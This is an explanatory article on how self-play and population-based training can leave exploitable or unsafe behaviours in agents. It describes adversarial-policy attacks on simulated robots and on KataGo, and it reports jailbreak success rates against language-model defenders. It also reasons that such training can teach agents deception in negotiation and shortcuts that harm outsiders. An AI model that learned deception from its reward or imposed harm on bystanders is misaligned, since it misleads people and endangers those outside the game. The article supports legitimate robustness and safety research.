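# Whether self-play and population-based training keep exploitable or unsafe AI behaviours alive

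## How self-play and population training work, and how a bad behaviour can survive them

In self-play, an artificial agent learns by playing a game against itself or earlier copies of itself. Researchers have used it to build programs that outperform human experts at Go, chess, poker and video games. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes these results and the method's limits. Population-based training extends the idea to many agents at once. Neither method needs a human teacher, because the training itself produces the opponents. But an agent may then finish training having faced only opponents that the same training produced. A fault that none of them can exploit, or that all of them benefit from, will never have reduced its reward.

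Training changes an agent's policy, a rule that takes in what the agent observes and gives a probability for each available action. Today the policy is usually a neural network. As the agent plays, the environment returns a number called the reward, which in a board game may be just +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy to increase the total reward it collects on average.

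In self-play, an agent trains against another policy, which in the simplest version is a frozen copy of itself. Once the agent beats the copy by some margin, a frozen copy of the improved agent becomes the next opponent, and the process repeats. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write this as a sequence v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, where each agent comes from training the previous one to score better against a frozen copy of itself. Some designers instead draw opponents evenly from every earlier version, and others use only recent versions.

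### Two meanings of population-based training

The phrase "population-based training" covers two procedures that have little in common beyond the use of many agents.

In population-based training, an agent learns by playing against a population of opponents. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, use a simple version with one main agent and n opponents that differ only in their random starting weights. They alternate between improving the opponents against a fixed main agent and improving the main agent against fixed opponents. The hope is that facing many opponents will teach the agent something more general than how to play against itself. This takes more computation, since all n opponents need training as well as the main agent. DeepMind's leagues for the video game StarCraft II are a much larger and more managed version of the same idea.

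The other procedure copies the best agents and varies the copies, and its members need not play one another. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to tune hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that control how a network learns. Each member of the population trains separately with its own settings. In one variant, the procedure periodically compares scores and replaces the weights and settings of a member in the bottom 20% with those of a random member from the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, and the member resumes training. On a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, 40 agents trained this way reached 106% of human performance on average, against 93% for 40 agents with randomly chosen settings and no copying.

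Copying makes the method work, but it can also spread faults. The procedure copies the whole network because it cannot separate the weights that earned the high score from those that hold an unrelated flaw. When Jaderberg and colleagues drew the family trees of their populations for Atari games and image generation, they found that all the final agents in each population descended from a single initial agent. Several lineages lasted a long time before dying out, so the search was not narrow from the start. Still, if the winning ancestor had a flaw that did not affect its score, all its descendants began with that flaw, and only later training could remove it. A population of 45 agents with one common ancestor therefore gives much less protection against such flaws than 45 independent attempts would.

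Population-based training also selects greedily, using scores at the moment of comparison. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes how this tends to produce worse results later in training than good hand-made schedules, which keep the learning rate high for much of training before lowering it. Jaderberg and colleagues saw a related problem in populations of ten or fewer, which could get stuck for lack of variety.

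### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

The kind of game determines whether a fault hurts the player that has it. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one side's gain is the other side's loss. In a general-sum game the players' interests partly overlap, so both can gain or both can lose.

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, each a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only their own. The prisoner's dilemma shows that an equilibrium need not be good for the players. In the version Zhang and colleagues give, two prisoners separately choose whether to confess or lie. If both lie, each serves 2 years, and if both confess, each serves 7. If only one confesses, the confessor serves 1 year and the liar 8. Confessing is the best response to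 either choice, so in equilibrium both confess and serve 7 years, though both would have served 2 if they had lied.

In a two-player zero-sum game equilibrium has a stronger meaning. There is one number, the value of the game, that each side can secure however well the other plays. This makes it possible to measure how far a policy falls short. Write u₁(π₁, π₂) for player 1's average payoff when the players use policies π₁ and π₂, and u₂ for player 2's payoff, which is −u₁. Then

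exploitability(π₁, π₂) = ½ × [ max over π₁′ of u₁(π₁′, π₂) + max over π₂′ of u₂(π₁, π₂′) ]

The first term is the most that player 1 could earn with a best response to π₂, and the second is the most that player 2 could earn with a best response to π₁. The two terms cancel at equilibrium, so exploitability is zero there and positive everywhere else. The exploitability of a single policy is the value of the game minus what the policy earns against its worst-case opponent. In a symmetric game, where both sides have the same options and the value is zero, this equals what that opponent wins per game.

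*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. Exploitability therefore doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. It also can't be computed exactly in very large games, because the calculation has to go through every decision point, and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10¹⁶⁰ of them. Timbers and colleagues instead train an attacker against the frozen policy and report how much it wins, which gives a lower bound on exploitability. The amount of training the attacker needs gives some idea of how hard the weakness is to find.

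### Rock-paper-scissors and fictitious play

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who always throws rock loses every game to an opponent who always throws paper, so the exploitability of "always rock" is 1, the maximum. A player who throws rock 60% of the time and the other two 20% each loses an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per game to the same opponent. A player who throws each a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent.

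Suppose each new agent in the self-play loop is a best response to the last. Starting from rock, the next agent plays paper, the next scissors, and after three steps training is back at rock. Every agent has an exploitability of 1, but the training record looks like steady improvement because each new agent beats the one before it 100% of the time. The average of the three agents, which plays each throw one third of the time, has an exploitability of 0.

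This pattern, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is called non-transitivity. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that self-play relies on its absence, because it treats a win over the latest agent as progress against all the earlier ones. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between such agents splits into a transitive part, where each agent has a rating and the higher rating wins, and a cyclic part, where wins against some agents come with losses against others. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that games such as Go and StarCraft II combine the two, with skill running up the axis of the top and cycles running around it, and that training therefore needs populations of strategies.

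If the average is safe where the individual agents are not, an obvious remedy is to train against the average. George Brown proposed this method, called fictitious play, in 1951. At every step, each player counts the opponent's past moves and plays a best response to those frequencies, as if the opponent will keep mixing moves in the same proportions. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact sequence for rock-paper-scissors when both players break ties in the same fixed order. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, paper nine times, and so on. The exploitability figures below follow from Wang's counts.

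| Throws so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average | Exploitability of the latest throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 | 1 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.0022 | 1 |

The player's average strategy approaches one third each of rock, paper and scissors, and it becomes ten times less exploitable with a hundred times as many throws. But the player's strategy at any given moment does not improve at all. For example, the last 59 of the first 900 throws are all scissors.

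Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in fictitious play, the exploitability of the average strategy goes to zero in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. This is weaker support for self-play in general than it is sometimes taken to be. The theorem concerns the average of everything played, whereas engineers often deploy the most recent network. Neural versions of fictitious play do try to produce an average. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) describes the standard recipe, in which reinforcement learning stands in for the exact best response and a second network learns to imitate the agent's past behaviour. But the theorem assumes exact best responses. As Czempin and Gleave note, reinforcement learning may settle on a response that is only locally good, and a network may be unable to represent the best one.

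The theorem covers only the limit of endless play, so it doesn't guarantee how quickly exploitability falls. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability shrinks like 1/√t after t steps, and mathematicians long hoped that this rate would hold generally. Wang constructed a game with ten actions in which it shrinks only like t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that for any whole number k from 2 upwards, some game has the rate t^(−1/k). Their game for k = 8 has 76 actions per player, and at that rate, making the average strategy ten times less exploitable takes 100 million times as many steps. Nobody has shown that ordinary games converge this slowly, but these specially built ones rule out any general guarantee about how many steps are enough.

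*Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) shows that in certain zero-sum games with a range of equilibria, the average strategy in fictitious play gets ever closer to the range without settling at any one point in it. Exploitability still approaches zero, because it is zero everywhere in the range, but the mixture an engineer ends up with depends on when training stops. Outside zero-sum games, the average is not guaranteed to approach equilibrium at all. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describe Lloyd Shapley's non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors, in which fictitious play never reaches equilibrium.

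The theory has also not been a good guide to which methods do best in practice. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared algorithms over more than 7,000 training runs in five large games where they could compute exploitability exactly. Deep-learning methods derived from fictitious play and related algorithms did not outperform generic reinforcement learning methods.

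### Why self-play should remove weaknesses

There is nonetheless a good argument that self-play corrects an agent's mistakes. Suppose a chess agent tends to leave its queen undefended in some type of position. Its opponent is an equally skilled copy that is rewarded for winning. Sooner or later the copy takes the queen, wins, and becomes more likely to do so again. The careless move then loses games, so training makes it rarer. The opponent has also improved, so smaller mistakes begin to matter. Balduzzi and colleagues add that evenly matched opponents help the agent learn, because against a much weaker player it wins whatever it does and learns nothing.

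Czempin and Gleave compare self-play to adversarial training, the practice of training a model on attacks found against it. Players in a zero-sum game are adversaries, so self-play resembles continuous adversarial training, and one might expect it to produce robust policies. This argument holds in the ideal case, where a policy in a symmetric zero-sum game is a best response to itself. No opponent can then gain against it, so its exploitability is zero.

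However, this argument depends on four conditions, and a bad behaviour can survive if any of them fails. First, some opponent in training has to discover how to punish the fault. Second, the agent has to retain the lesson. Third, the behaviour has to put some player at a disadvantage, because otherwise no player has a reason to punish it. Fourth, the reward has to penalise the behaviour.

### Four ways a bad behaviour can survive

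A bad behaviour can survive training if opponents rarely punish it, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the agent and its training opponents are evenly matched, a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the agent has a flaw that loses the game whenever play reaches a certain kind of position. In training, this happens by accident in 1 game in 100,000. Fixing the flaw would turn those losses into even games, raising the average score by 0.00001 and the win rate by 0.0005 percentage points. A habit that added 0.1 percentage points to the win rate elsewhere would be worth 200 times as much. Because results vary randomly from game to game, it would take roughly 10 billion games to detect the effect of fixing the flaw in the average score.

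If an opponent learns to force the position in 95 games out of 100, it wins those 95 and about half of the remaining five, or 97.5% overall. The agent's average score drops from about zero to −0.95, even though the agent hasn't changed. The flaw's effect on training depends on how often the available opponents run into it, while exploitability is measured against the opponent best able to exploit the agent.

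The calculation somewhat understates how much reinforcement learning can learn from a rare defeat, because it can trace a loss back to particular moves. A more serious objection is that self-play rewards the opponent for learning the forcing moves, but it does so only once the opponent has had some success to build on. If half of the attack earns nothing, reward does not lead towards the other half. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess attacker that learned to beat an agent saved early in training but failed against later versions. They think it failed because it never happened on a first win to learn from. An attacker's failure is therefore weak evidence that no exploitable weakness exists. Balduzzi and colleagues make the equivalent point about populations, that paper looks unbeatable where only rock and paper have ever appeared. The best-known case of a weakness surviving self-play is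 that of the superhuman Go programs that lose to one simple strategy.

**A bad behaviour can return after training has punished it.** In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that gives up rock because its opponents play paper will return to rock once they switch to scissors. Neural networks can also lose a skill because recent training hasn't required it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's account of its agent for the video game Dota 2, calls this "strategy collapse". The agent needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor, so it forgets how to play against other opponents. To counter this, OpenAI played 80% of training games against the latest version and 20% against past ones.

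Old opponents help only as long as the agent keeps playing them. In OpenAI's scheme, each defeat of a past version lowered the score that decided how often the agent faced it again. This saves computation on opponents the agent can no longer learn from, but if the agent starts losing to one of them again, the relapse might go undetected for a while. When their attacker beat their own Go agent on nearly full boards, Timbers and colleagues suspected that the agent had forgotten how to play such positions, which they guessed it had seen only at the very start of training.

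**A bad behaviour can survive when it benefits all the players and harms an outsider.** In the prisoner's dilemma, the two prisoners would be better off if they both lied. Training that rewarded their combined result would teach them to lie well, and the person who wanted the truth has no policy in the game, so cannot push back. Similarly, two delivery robots might each save ten seconds by cutting across a footpath. Neither gains by punishing the other, since the risk falls on pedestrians, so more self-play will only make both robots better at the shortcut. A larger population of robots would not help either, unless some member of it represented the pedestrians.

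Cooperation learned in training can also be a weakness. Czempin and Gleave write that agents trained in games with shared gains may have learned to cooperate in ways that others can exploit. They expect such agents to be easier targets than agents trained in zero-sum games, but they did not test this.

**A bad behaviour can survive because the score rewards it.** Training then works as designed, but the problem is what the score measures. Jaderberg and colleagues guarded against a mild form of this when they used population-based training on image generators. They planned to report a standard quality score but used a different, related score to choose which networks to copy, because selecting on the reported one might have fitted the networks to the test. The Go attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained is a plainer example. It won under the computer environment's rules, which counted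 stones that human players would have removed from the board as dead, but it lost those games by human scoring.

Stronger competition makes this kind of fault worse. If a trick raises the score and opponents learn it, the agent has to learn it too to match them. Under the copying method, the agents that use the trick best are the ones the others are copied from.

### Exploitable and unsafe are different faults

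A policy is exploitable if it loses to an opponent that targets it. It is unsafe if it harms people or breaks rules that its designers meant it to follow. A policy can be both, as when another driver can trick a self-driving car into a crash. Czempin and Gleave name autonomous driving and automated trading as settings where adversarial opponents would be dangerous. But neither property implies the other, because exploitability depends only on the players' rewards, which may not account for everyone who is harmed.

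Exploitability doesn't measure safety. A Go program with a serious weakness is highly exploitable but harms nobody, while the delivery robots on the footpath are unsafe even though it may be impossible for any rival robot to beat them. Deception can also be part of unexploitable play. A poker player who never bluffs reveals the strength of every hand, so an agent approaching equilibrium learns to bluff, which is acceptable in poker. The same training in a negotiation would give an agent the same reason to make misleading statements, and a falling exploitability figure would not indicate the problem.

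Training against more varied opponents, stronger attackers and more past versions addresses faults that some player could have punished, including those that training never found or has since forgotten. If every player benefits from a behaviour, or the score rewards it, the same measures may only produce a more capable version of it. Removing it requires changing the game itself, either by counting outsiders' losses in the reward or by scoring something else.

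## Simulated fighters beaten by strange opponents, and the test of a population as a defence

A strong agent can lose to a kind of opponent that self-play never produced. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, showed this with simulated robots that wrestle, kick and block. They took agents that had finished self-play, froze them so they could no longer learn, and trained a new opponent (the "adversary") against each frozen agent (the "victim"). The adversaries reliably beat most of the victims, some without standing up.

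Trapit Bansal and colleagues had trained the victims extensively, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps, where a step is one round of observing and acting. The victims trained against randomly chosen older versions of the other player, which is the usual precaution against forgetting what they had learned earlier.

The players competed in four games. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a player wins if it is still standing after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. Each player observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

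### How the adversaries won

Freezing the victim makes the attack fairly simple, because the adversary can treat an unchanging opponent as part of its environment and train with ordinary reinforcement learning. Gleave and colleagues rewarded the adversary only at the end of each game, for winning, and gave it no access to the victim's network. They trained it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim had trained for, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

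In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary played the blocker. It fell to the ground in a contorted position and stayed there, and the runner usually failed to get past. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues repeated the games with a "masked" runner, which was the same network but always received a typical starting position for the blocker instead of its real one.

| Blocker | Blocker's wins against the normal runner | Blocker's wins against the masked runner |
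|---|---|---|
| Normal self-play opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

A masked runner, which cannot see its opponent, does worse against a normal blocker but wins 99% of the time against the adversary. The adversary therefore beats an unmasked runner almost entirely through what the runner sees, and hardly blocks it physically.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would have the same effect, using one that moved at random and another that lay limp. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, so the runner could cope with odd behaviour in general. It failed against particular postures that the adversary had found by trial and error. In Kick and Defend, however, the random and limp opponents won 30% to 50% of games, so some of the adversary's success there may reflect a more general fragility.

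The results in Sumo Humans were more mixed. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, because falling over loses the game at once. In 88% of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversaries won 62% and 45% of games, which was worse than ordinary self-play opponents did.

The adversaries did much worse in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this, because an adversary controlling an ant can change only 15 numbers in the victim's observations (the ant's joint positions), compared with 24 for a humanoid. The comparison supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a four-legged robot is also harder to knock off balance.

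The adversary beats the normal runner, the masked runner beats the adversary, and the normal runner does better than the masked one against ordinary blockers. Which runner does better therefore depends on the blocker, although these look like games in which a better player should beat a worse one whatever their styles. Gleave and colleagues concluded that researchers should be cautious about self-play even in games that seem free of rock-paper-scissors cycles.

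### Attacking a frozen agent as a test

Training an adversary against a frozen victim can also reveal weaknesses before deployment. It requires only playing many games against the agent, and a successful adversary demonstrates the fault concretely. The same general approach later exposed the weakness described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

Some researchers now track progress during training by testing how well attackers can exploit an agent. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports such a test of Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through self-play. Attackers earned an average of about 1.0 per round against a version saved after 10,000 training steps, but only about 0.25 against versions that had trained for longer. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes similar attacks on agents trained in a two-player game. Almost all of these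 agents were harder to exploit than one that had trained only in the single-player version. Self-play seems to remove many weaknesses, even if it leaves others.

But many studies do not run this test. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained humanoid robots to box and ran the finished policies on real machines. In simulation, an agent trained against its opponent's past versions won 62% of bouts against one trained only against the latest version, and their full method won 76% against the same opponent. They judged the agents by matches between separately trained policies and did not train an adversary against any of them. The victims in the 2019 experiments had also done well against a range of normal opponents, so we can learn little from such results about what a dedicated attacker could achieve.

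### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary that beat it. Gleave and colleagues tried this in You Shall Not Pass. It cut the adversary's win rate from nearly 90% to around 10%, but the retrained runner forgot how to play against a normal blocker. They then trained another runner against a random mixture of the adversary and the normal blocker. This runner resisted the adversary about as well and forgot less, though the normal blocker won 57% of games against it, roughly ten percentage points more than against the original runner.

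Gleave and colleagues froze both retrained runners and trained new adversaries against them. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first adversary had, but they used a different trick, lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. They also beat the original runner, so this second weakness probably existed before the retraining.

Gleave and colleagues still saw some promise in the result. The retrained runners no longer collapsed when they saw an opponent in a strange posture, and an attacker now had to make physical contact to beat them. The team ran only one round of retraining, and several more might have closed off the remaining attacks.

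*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) attributes the failure to overfitting. A victim that retrains against one attacker learns to beat that attacker and may become worse against others. Training both sides together doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because each can keep adapting to the other without converging. The paper proposes making the attacker and the victim learn at different speeds, so that the victim improves its worst-case result instead of adapting to its current attacker. In simulated sumo, victims trained this way were less exploitable than those trained by self-play or fictitious play.

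Gleave and colleagues had suggested another remedy, training the victim against a growing population of agents. Designers would keep adding new agents, and each would train for a long time against a fixed opponent.

### Testing a population as a defence

Czempin and Gleave tested a simpler version of this idea, with a fixed-size population whose members all started training together. They attacked every finished agent with newly trained adversaries, which makes their experiment the most direct test of whether population training removes exploitable behaviour.

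They used two small zero-sum games. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. In Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the target, and an aggressor has to work it out by watching the defender. The aggressor gets more reward the closer it is to the target and the farther away the defender is.

For each setting, Czempin and Gleave trained five victims from different random starting points and attacked each with three adversaries. Each victim trained for 25 million steps and each adversary for up to 50 million.

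In Laser Tag, the adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating self-play victims, less than 60% of the steps used to train those victims. The victims varied widely, and some were hard to beat. Czempin and Gleave then trained agents against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Larger populations generally delayed the first successful attack, and with 80 opponents the adversary needed almost twice as many steps as against self-play victims. The relationship was noisy, and each further increase made less difference.

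In Simple Push, adversaries succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which each player could send the other one of 50 tokens per turn. The tokens had no effect on the game or the score, so an ideal player would ignore them, but they gave the adversary more of the victim's input to manipulate. The attack failed when the channel had only 10 tokens. This fits the earlier idea that agents become easier to confuse as an opponent controls more of what they observe.

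With the channel in place, an adversary playing the defender earned almost twice as much as the normal defender did against a self-play aggressor. Against aggressors trained with a population, it earned about as much as a normal defender. But populations of 4, 8 and 16 were no better than a population of 2. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, which two opponents may be enough to cover, while Laser Tag allows many more variations.

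### What the population costs

The Laser Tag result is less impressive when the opponents' training is counted. Every member of the population trained for as long as the main agent, so using n opponents took n + 1 times as many steps as training the main agent alone. With 80 opponents, the total was 81 × 25 million, or about 2 billion steps. This raised the training an attacker needed from under 15 million steps to under 30 million. As a share of the defender's total training, however, the attacker's training fell from as much as 60% to about 1.5%.

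Czempin and Gleave argue that training against a population can still be worth the extra computing power. If a company limits how many games outsiders can play against its agent, doubling the number an attacker needs is useful. They also point out that once self-play has converged, running it for longer usually achieves nothing, whereas a population gives the defender a way to use more computing power. It is unclear how the method would scale. If the population has to grow with the size of the environment, it will soon need too much computing power, but if it only has to match the number of broad strategies, a complicated game might need few opponents.

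In Laser Tag, whether population training appears more robust than self-play depends on when the attack stops. As the adversaries kept training towards 50 million steps, they eventually beat the population-trained victims on average, while their average score against self-play victims fell, so self-play looked safer by the end. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against self-play victims was unstable and that the adversaries got worse. That seems plausible, and a real attacker would keep the best version from earlier in training.

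### Comparisons with equal computation

Czempin and Gleave did not compare the two methods with the same total amount of training. A fair comparison for the population of 80 would be either a single self-play agent trained for 2 billion steps or whichever of 81 separately trained self-play agents best resisted attack. The best of 81 could be a strong competitor, given how much the self-play victims varied. No one appears to have published either comparison with freshly trained adversaries in a two-player game.

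Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) ran the closest early test of a population as a defence in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*. They trained single robots to move while an adversary disturbed their motor commands, and kept the total number of steps the same however many adversaries they used. In their example, a robot walks east in a wind. If the wind in training always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops. Adversaries that push from different directions teach it to walk carefully.

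Under unfamiliar physical conditions, a one-legged hopping robot earned an average reward of 472 when trained with no adversary, 913 with one, 1,598 with three and 1,565 with five. Performance roughly declined from there up to eleven adversaries, the most tested. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that when the total amount of training is fixed, each member of a large population gets too little. Czempin and Gleave avoided this by training every opponent fully, which is why their populations needed so much computation.

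Vinitsky and colleagues also tested agents against adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained with one adversary did very badly, while those trained with three still performed well. This is good evidence that the first group had overfitted to a single opponent, but the test is weaker than a fresh attack because these adversaries had learned to disturb a different agent.

*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained drones to chase and evade each other, either by plain self-play or against stored past opponents, at matched budgets. Plain self-play gave the best average results against other learned opponents. Against a simple scripted pursuer, however, the self-play evader was in view 12.3% of the time, compared with 6.1% for an evader trained on randomly chosen past opponents and 5.3% for one trained mostly on those that had beaten it. The self-play evader's figure had been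 4.0% early in training, so it seems to have lost some of its skill against a basic opponent while learning to face advanced ones. These are averages over only two training runs, and Tang and colleagues trained no new adversaries against the finished drones.

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared a population of four attacker and four defender language models with a single attacker and defender. One set of defenders reviewed code for hidden security flaws, and another blocked harmful requests. On code from unfamiliar applications, accuracy was 64.8% with the population and 61.4% with the pair, where guessing would give 50%. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that drew a harmful answer, was 4.6% with the population and 8.2% with the pair.

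Part of this gain came from a new scoring method, which compares each member of the population with others that faced the same task. With more ordinary scoring, the population scored 62.5% on code, and 5.9% of attacks succeeded. Having several agents therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement on code and nearly two-thirds of the improvement on harmful requests. These figures come from fixed test sets, so they don't show how the defenders would fare against an attacker trained to beat them. Pahwa and colleagues did not try populations larger than four.

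### Whether the opponents are really different

Czempin and Gleave's opponents differed only in their random starting weights, so eighty of them may have learned far fewer than eighty strategies. *PopGen* (2026) gives an example from a cooperative game in which two partners have to meet at one of four landmarks. Populations of four agents, trained separately from different random starts, covered only 2.8 of the landmarks on average, and in one population all four agents chose the same landmark.

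Czempin and Gleave asked whether a smaller population could do as well if its members trained to be as different from one another as possible. Later results suggest that diversity alone is not enough. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) compares ways of choosing which strategies to add to a population in small card games. At equal budgets, a method that favoured diverse additions left the population more exploitable than one that searched for additions that would improve the whole population. Adding a diversity bonus to the better method helped clearly in one simplified form of poker and inconsistently elsewhere. An agent learns little from a new opponent that differs from all the others but doesn't exploit any weakness.

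Opponents from different designers are another source of variety. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, used 43 programs, most of them written independently for competitions held around 2000. The programs try to predict each other's throws over a game of 1,000 throws. An agent that trained with this population won an average of 258 more throws per game than it lost, and its toughest opponent among the 43 beat it by only about 11. The best of the basic learning agents that trained only against a copy of the same type lost by about 9 to its toughest opponent, but it broke even on average, much as random throwing would.

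The varied population thus taught the agent to exploit weak opponents without becoming very exploitable itself. But the agent was tested against the same 43 programs it had trained against, and they are not the strongest possible attackers. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new attackers against each of the 43 programs, the program's most damaging rival in the population did, on average, only about three-quarters as much damage as the new attacker.

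## Go: superhuman programs that lose to a simple strategy

The simulated fighters that lost to strange opponents were not very skilled, so better training might have removed their weakness. Go is a harder test. KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu first published in 2019, learned by self-play and is stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though human amateurs can beat the adversary. Researchers have since tried several ways to remove the weakness, which have made the attack more difficult, but new adversaries still win.

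### How KataGo learns

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19×19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of each player's chance of winning.

KataGo also searches ahead before each move, trying promising moves and replies and using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits. Each visit follows one line of play and usually adds one new position to the search tree. With no search, KataGo plays from the network's move probabilities.

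KataGo plays better with search than its network does alone, and training uses this difference to improve the network, as Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The program plays many games against itself, searching at every move. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search rated highest and the winner of each game. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Wu named the program after *kata*, the martial-arts sequences that people practise alone, because it trains by playing against itself.

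By 2022, training KataGo's strongest network had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor. Wang's team estimated that even without search, this network played about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 search visits per move, it was much stronger than the best humans.

The team chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They reasoned that self-play would already have removed any exploit that was easy to find.

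### Training an adversary

The team froze KataGo and trained a new network, the adversary, against it, much as Gleave and colleagues had done with the simulated fighters. The adversary also searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team needed to run KataGo's network, which anyone can do with a free program, but didn't need access to its weights.

An untrained network would lose almost every game against a program this strong, so it would struggle to learn how to win. The team therefore first trained the adversary against early versions of KataGo. As the adversary's win rate rose, they moved it to later versions and then to versions that searched more.

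The first successful adversary exploited the way Go games end. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass. The adversary created positions in which KataGo, playing without search, passed too early, then passed as well while it was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. The team then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

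The researchers repeated the attack against the repaired program, and the adversary learned a quite different strategy. It did not depend on passing, and nobody has been able to block it with a simple rule.

### The cyclic attack

The new attack depends on how players capture stones. Stones of the same colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

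A surrounded group can still be safe if it encloses two separate empty points, which players call eyes. The opponent cannot fill one eye while the other is open, because a stone placed there would have no liberties. Players call such a group alive. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead, even if its stones are still on the board.

In the cyclic attack, the adversary places a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a large ring, which the adversary gradually surrounds in turn. KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring and plays elsewhere. The adversary then fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, gaining so many points that KataGo cannot recover.

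KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. An ordinary human player would see the danger much sooner.

Training the cyclic adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of games against a million visits per move and 72% against ten million, with 50 games in each case. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Search probably helps so slowly because it uses the same network to evaluate the ring, and can correct a wrong evaluation only by looking far enough ahead to reach the capture.

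The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that such rock-paper-scissors cycles should matter less in Go as skill increases. The adversary shows that a program can reach the top of the skill range and still lose to a player far below it. This does not refute their general argument, since the adversary is not a skilled player.

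The same attack also worked on a version of KataGo saved about a quarter of the way through training, but it worked poorly on a much earlier version. An attack developed against that early version also worked poorly on later ones. Self-play had therefore changed KataGo's weaknesses, but the later weakness seems to have lasted through roughly the last three-quarters of training, while the program became much stronger at ordinary Go.

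Self-play may have failed to remove the weakness because both players used the same network. If one player rates a ring as alive, its opponent does too and is unlikely to try to capture it. A dedicated adversary can learn from games against KataGo that the ring is vulnerable, even though KataGo's network rates it as alive.

### People and other programs can use the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying records of the adversary's games. Playing without computer help on an online Go server, Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. Pelrine even won after letting the bot start with nine stones on the board, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 search visits per move.

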